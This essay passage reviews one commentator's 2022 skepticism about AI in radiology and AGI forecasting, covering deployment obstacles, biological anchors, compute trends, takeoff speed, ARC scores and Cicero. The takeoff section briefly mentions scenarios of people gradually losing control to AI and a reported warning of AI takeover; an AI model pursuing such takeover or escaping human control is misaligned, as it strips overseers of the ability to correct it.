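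The economist Joshua Gans, who was present when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's forecast that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training doctors. The advice was plainly bad. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton has since conceded that he looked too narrowly at image analysis and expected change too soon, though he still thinks he was right about the direction.

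### Limits of the models

Some of the delay comes from the models themselves. Mousa explains that most radiology models detect one finding in one type of image, so a doctor would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans. Accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on data from another hospital. Developers often miss this because they test at only one hospital, as they did for 38% of the 2024 models with a reported number of test sites. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as hemorrhages because the staples leave bright streaks in the image.

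These failures, which are close to what Elton described in 2022, have not gone away. At a radiology conference in December 2025, researchers reported that approved tools may do worse in clinics than in published studies, especially where many patients have had breast-conserving therapy (AuntMinnie, *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature*, 2025). In *AI in Healthcare* (2026), Reiter argues that benchmarks can weed out very bad systems but cannot identify good ones, and that studies of real-world benefit remain rare.

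An accurate model can also fail to help the person using it. Mammography was an early example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, after trials in which doctors with the software did better than doctors without it. Researchers then examined about 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics. Doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer than before. A 2004 experiment suggests one reason. Specialists who read films with the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group without prompts found 68% on the same films. Many doctors seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

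Those programs were primitive, but something similar happens with language models. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* describes a 2026 randomized trial by Bean and colleagues on medical decisions by members of the public. The models alone identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them identified it in fewer than 34.5%. On this task, at least, most of the gap between demonstration and use came from how people and the models interacted, and testing the models' accuracy alone would not have shown it.

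### Law, payment and the rest of the job

Other obstacles would remain even if the models were perfect. The FDA requires a physician to read the scan when a tool is only assistive, and it has much stricter requirements for tools that work alone. A company that retrains an approved model has to seek approval again. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, and one sells a policy clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR got around the insurance problem by promising to compensate clinics for the software's errors if the clinics followed the rules for its use.

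Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. If AI did all of that reading instantly, the other 64% of the work would remain, so each radiologist could handle at most 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many scans. Between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals replaced film with faster digital systems, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%. With growth on that scale, hospitals would need about 2% more radiologists than before, even with the AI.

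The result depends heavily on the 36%. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. If reading takes 90% of someone's time, the same calculation allows ten times as many scans, and demand would have to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed. Having other tasks therefore protects some radiologists much more than others.

### Whether radiology is a guide to other jobs

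Mousa thinks many of the more sophisticated knowledge jobs resemble radiology, because their tasks are varied, mistakes can be serious and people buy more of the service when it becomes cheaper. She contrasts them with content moderation, where machines make 94% of the decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. The same reader replied that regulation and payment rules explain far more of radiology's resilience than growing demand does. Software developers lack that protection, so AI should affect them differently.

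The reply is right about replacement. A hospital trying to dismiss its radiologists would face legal and insurance obstacles before the software's shortcomings became a problem, and few employers of programmers face anything comparable. Programmers can also test code within seconds, while a missed tumor may not be discovered for years. Code completion arrived quickly, as Elton had expected of it and three other uses.

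But legal protection cannot explain why a model loses accuracy at a second hospital, or why mammography software led to more biopsies without finding more cancer. The rules are partly a response to such results. IDx-DR shows that regulators will let software work alone when its makers can demonstrate that it is safe within set limits. Radiology is a reasonable guide to other licensed work in which mistakes can lead to lawsuits, but a poor guide to the pace of AI development, because AI research is largely writing code and running experiments, which require no medical license or malpractice insurance.

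## Forecasts, trends and Elton's later statements (2022 to 2026)

Elton gave no date for AGI in 2022, and his comments that year show that he distrusted the methods people use to forecast one. In January he objected to biological anchors, a method the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra set out in a 2020 draft report.

### Biological anchors

Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, and from that how much a developer would need to train transformative AI. She then used trends in chip prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms to project when somebody could afford that much. Her median in 2020 was about 2050. Elton objected that her method assumes somebody will know the right algorithm by the time the hardware exists.

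A rough calculation supports him. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, close to Cotra's central estimate, then a 30-year-old's brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations over about 10⁹ seconds. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3. GPT-4, released in 2023, took well over 10²⁴ by outside estimates, and it was not AGI. Matching the amount of computation in a human life is therefore not enough to produce AGI.

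Cotra allowed for this by also giving weight to much larger anchors. The largest, about 10⁴¹ operations, is her estimate of all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. A developer who could repeat evolution's search would not have to know the algorithm beforehand, so this anchor partly addresses Elton's objection. But it is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime figure. If the computing power that developers can afford grows tenfold every two years, using this anchor instead of the lifetime one makes the forecast date 34 years later.

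In August 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have since argued about why her original forecast missed. Some blame only her estimate of how fast algorithms improve. One reader objected that Cotra's own update lists about five changes that shorten her timelines, and that none of them simply raises that rate. If algorithms do explain the miss, Elton found the weak point in the method, but algorithms improved faster than Cotra had assumed, the opposite of what a skeptic would expect.

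Some people think AGI needs a new kind of algorithm. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten repeated the reply that the big laboratories are content to scale for now, but can all start searching for a new approach at once if scaling stops working. This makes a long delay less likely, though nobody knows how hard the search would be.

### Knightian uncertainty

In February 2022 Elton described the arrival of AGI as Knightian uncertainty, a term named after the economist Frank Knight for uncertainty to which nobody can assign a well-founded probability. A casino can calculate the odds of a roulette wheel, but forecasters have no earlier AGIs from which to calculate a rate.

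If AGI needs one missing idea and the chance of finding it is the same every year, a 1% annual chance gives an 18% probability of finding it within 20 years. A 3% chance gives 46%, and a 10% chance gives 88%. A decade without the discovery has a probability of 90% at the 1% rate and 74% at the 3% rate, so a forecaster who has just lived through one has learned very little about which of those two rates is right.

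Elton's argument undermines confident long timelines as much as short ones. Being sure that AGI is at least 50 years away requires knowing that the yearly chance is tiny, and his argument gives no way to know that. His objection to Cotra also weakens confident long timelines. If the hardware is already good enough and only the algorithm is missing, AGI could arrive with less warning than her method suggests, because nobody would have to wait for better chips.

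Elton didn't apply the idea strictly. A month earlier he had put about 20% on the possibility that transformers would delay AGI, the sort of event he now thought nobody could assign a probability to. Such estimates are hard to avoid. A foundation deciding how much to spend on AI safety this year, for example, needs at least a rough idea of whether AGI is likely within ten years.

In the same month he wrote that he worried more about somebody copying the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception, language and planning. According to his profile at Carboncopies, an organization concerned with whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer), he had applied deep learning to electron microscope images of neural tissue. His work there focused on technologies for mapping the connections between neurons and on forecasting when emulation would arrive. Language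 models, which worried him less, have developed faster and led to the leading AI systems of 2026.

### The cost of computing

Elton was more optimistic about hardware than some other skeptics. Neil Thompson and colleagues (2021) argued in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* that computing costs would soon end scaling unless algorithms improved greatly. In their data, computation had grown with at least the ninth power of the improvement in performance. Halving a model's error would therefore take at least 512 (2⁹) times as much computation.

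In *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, Elton cited this work but suspected that it didn't allow enough for special-purpose hardware and Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. In late 2022, he agreed on LessWrong that scaling would soon hit a wall on current hardware. But he expected future AI to run on custom chips, including neuromorphic ones, whose design imitates neurons, and thought analog and asynchronous chips could be vastly more energy efficient.

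A 512-fold increase is nine doublings, which would take 18 years at the pace of Moore's law. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. At that rate, nine doublings would take less than seven years. This is growth of 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023.

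Elton was right to doubt that costs would soon stop scaling, though Moore's law is less than half of the reason. Moore's law alone would give growth of about 1.4 times a year. The rest has to come from better chip designs, which he had mentioned, and from companies buying far more chips, a factor he left out. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, across all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips.

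If computing power kept growing, as Elton expected, his doubts about GPT-N depended almost entirely on his claim that transformers could not use it to learn the right things.

### How much extra intelligence speeds up research

In June 2022 Elton discussed takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some researchers expect this to take days or months, because an AI that improves itself gets better at making further improvements. A LessWrong post had tried to model the returns on this self-improvement. Elton replied that this was probably one of the hardest things in the world to study scientifically, since the answer depends on the particular system and on how complicated the world is.

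He compared chess with medicine. A computer can simulate chess, so more computing power produces better play. Nobody can simulate human biology, so people or robots have to do slow experiments to understand even a small part of it. Suppose a research project takes twelve months, eight of them in the laboratory. If AI does the other four months' work a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over eight months, which makes it only about 1.5 times as fast. This calculation leaves out that better thinking could also reduce the number of experiments.

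Elton also pointed to a debate among economists over whether new ideas are getting harder to find. If they are, some of the extra intelligence will be taken up by harder problems. He doubted that fitting functions to data could settle such questions, for the same reason that he distrusted neural networks outside their training range.

Some evidence suggests that laboratory work is a real obstacle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. An experienced team, however, might gain much more from the same models by choosing better experiments.

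Elton concluded that slower takeoffs were more plausible. He liked the general thrust of *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which people gradually lose control to AI. A slow takeoff may still start soon and end badly. In November 2026 Christiano told a Toronto audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Elton's argument is weakest for mathematics, which doesn't need experiments, and for AI research itself, where computers can run most of them.

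### ARC as a test of generality

In another comment from June 2022, Elton recommended François Chollet's ARC test as a way to tell when AI had become general. Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than the skills it already has. ARC shows the solver a few pairs of small colored grids that all illustrate the same rule, for example that every enclosed area turns yellow. The solver then has to apply that rule to a new grid. Because the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, memorizing old puzzles helps less than it does on most tests.

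Elton called this a good direction and noted that AI was still far below human level. He added that performance across many tasks obviously matters too, and that Chollet's definition leaves it out.

Chollet and colleagues have since released harder versions of ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. The third version replaces the static grids with interactive environments. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

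The gap closed within eight months. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes verified results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 95.8% on the second version and 100% on the third. The 100% score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

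These scores count against Elton's skepticism more than most benchmark results do, because he endorsed the test before AI could pass it. But an almost 30-point difference between two setups suggests that engineering around the model still matters a lot. A score also does not show how much related practice a model had during training, which is essential to Chollet's idea of efficiency. A person who solves a puzzle after seeing three examples has learned more efficiently than a model that first needed thousands of similar puzzles.

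### Simulation and Cicero

Elton's opinion of language models changed little during 2022. Later that year he commented on a LessWrong post arguing that GPT simulates whatever its text describes. Elton thought a world simulator would probably be an important part of any AGI, at least for planning, but he saw no evidence that GPT was one. He pointed to research showing that GPT's accuracy at multiplication depends on how often the numbers appear in its training data. That frequency should make little difference to a system that had learned how to multiply.

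Drawing on his doctoral work, Elton stressed how hard it is to simulate physics. He noted that people are bad at it too and often cannot say which way a moving ball will curve. He expected gradient descent to find shortcuts rather than simulate the physics. This was a better argument than his January claim that no network could ever learn the rule behind a parabola, because it concerned what training is likely to find. He also asked what experiments could decide the question.

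On 28 November 2022, Elton discussed Cicero, Meta's AI system for playing *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Cicero had played at the level of strong human players in an online league, and another LessWrong user took this as a sign of rapid progress. Elton thought it suggested the opposite, relying on an overview by the computer scientist Ernest Davis that describes how much special work the system had required.

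A team had spent three years on Cicero. They collected 125,300 games people had played online and had experts annotate thousands of Cicero's early outputs. They generated artificial data to fix remaining problems, and they still needed a filter to remove nonsense from its messages. A small change to the game's rules would probably have meant retraining the whole system. Elton saw this extra work as a break from the scaling hypothesis.

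Elton described Cicero accurately, but Cicero was a poor test of scaling. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, about one sixty-fifth as many as GPT-3. Meta's engineers reached a high level of play with this small model and a lot of special design, so the project could not show what a much larger model would do without that design.

OpenAI released ChatGPT two days later. Like Cicero, it was more than a scaled-up network, because OpenAI had trained it further with people's ratings of its answers, so it did not refute Elton's doubts about scale alone. But it could do many different jobs without a separate three-year project for each, and the lack of transfer between tasks had been central to his reading of Cicero.

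### What Elton said from 2023 on

Elton's clearest recorded change of mind concerns AI in radiology. Pahuja's *Deploying Generative AI in Healthcare* summarizes an interview in which Elton said that his perspective on it had, in Pahuja's paraphrase, "significantly changed over the past year". He referred to his 2022 article calling it overhyped and said that ChatGPT and the version of GPT-4 that could interpret images had made him reconsider. The interview is apparently The AI in Business Podcast's *Generative AI for Healthcare*, released on 20 February 2024, which would place the change in about 2023.

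Elton now expected large models that handle both text and images to diagnose many conditions and act as a second reader for medical scans. He had become more hopeful about what the models could do, but not about how quickly hospitals would use them. According to Pahuja, he said few of the roughly 1,000 AI products with FDA approval had succeeded commercially, because a program that detects only one disease is seldom worth the cost of installing it. One product that had saved his hospital money used what he called "old school AI" to work out billing codes.

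The models that changed his mind were transformers, which he had expected another design to overtake soon. Nothing in the interview indicates that he also shortened his AGI timelines. Medical AI could be less overhyped than he had thought even if AGI still needed a new idea.

Elton's LessWrong activity and his interviews on The AI in Business Podcast contain no clear statement from after 2022 about AGI timelines. On the podcast, he discussed disease prediction in *Driving Disease Risk Prediction and Preventative Healthcare with AI* (2025) and genetic research in April 2025. On LessWrong, he has posted essays about vaccines, peer review and Cerebrolysin, a drug made from pig brains. He also organized meetups there in 2024 whose titles were questions about whether language models are enough and whether people should merge with AI. An organizer can raise such questions without having an answer,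 so the titles are not evidence of his opinion.

### How AI forecasts turned out

80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes how timelines shortened after OpenAI introduced its reasoning models o1 and o3 in late 2024 and early 2025. Skepticism returned during 2025, and in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict that AI would soon improve itself at an explosive rate. By its account, AI had meanwhile become a little more useful every month. Elton's distrust of dates looks sensible against that background, because opinion changed direction twice while AI kept improving.

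However, when Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, he concluded that almost everybody had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that figure by July.

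Todd forecast faster AI progress than most but still underestimated it. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September. Elton also underestimated progress when he forecast four modest improvements to commercial products, but he never gave a date for AGI that anyone could check.

Todd's results count against a strict belief in Knightian uncertainty. If nobody had any basis for prediction, AI experts should not have done better than professional-grade generalists, and the errors should not have been so heavily in one direction. But forecasters can extend trends in benchmark scores and revenue, then check their predictions within months. AGI depends on a threshold that people still define differently, so a good record on benchmarks and revenue is only limited evidence of skill at forecasting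 AGI.
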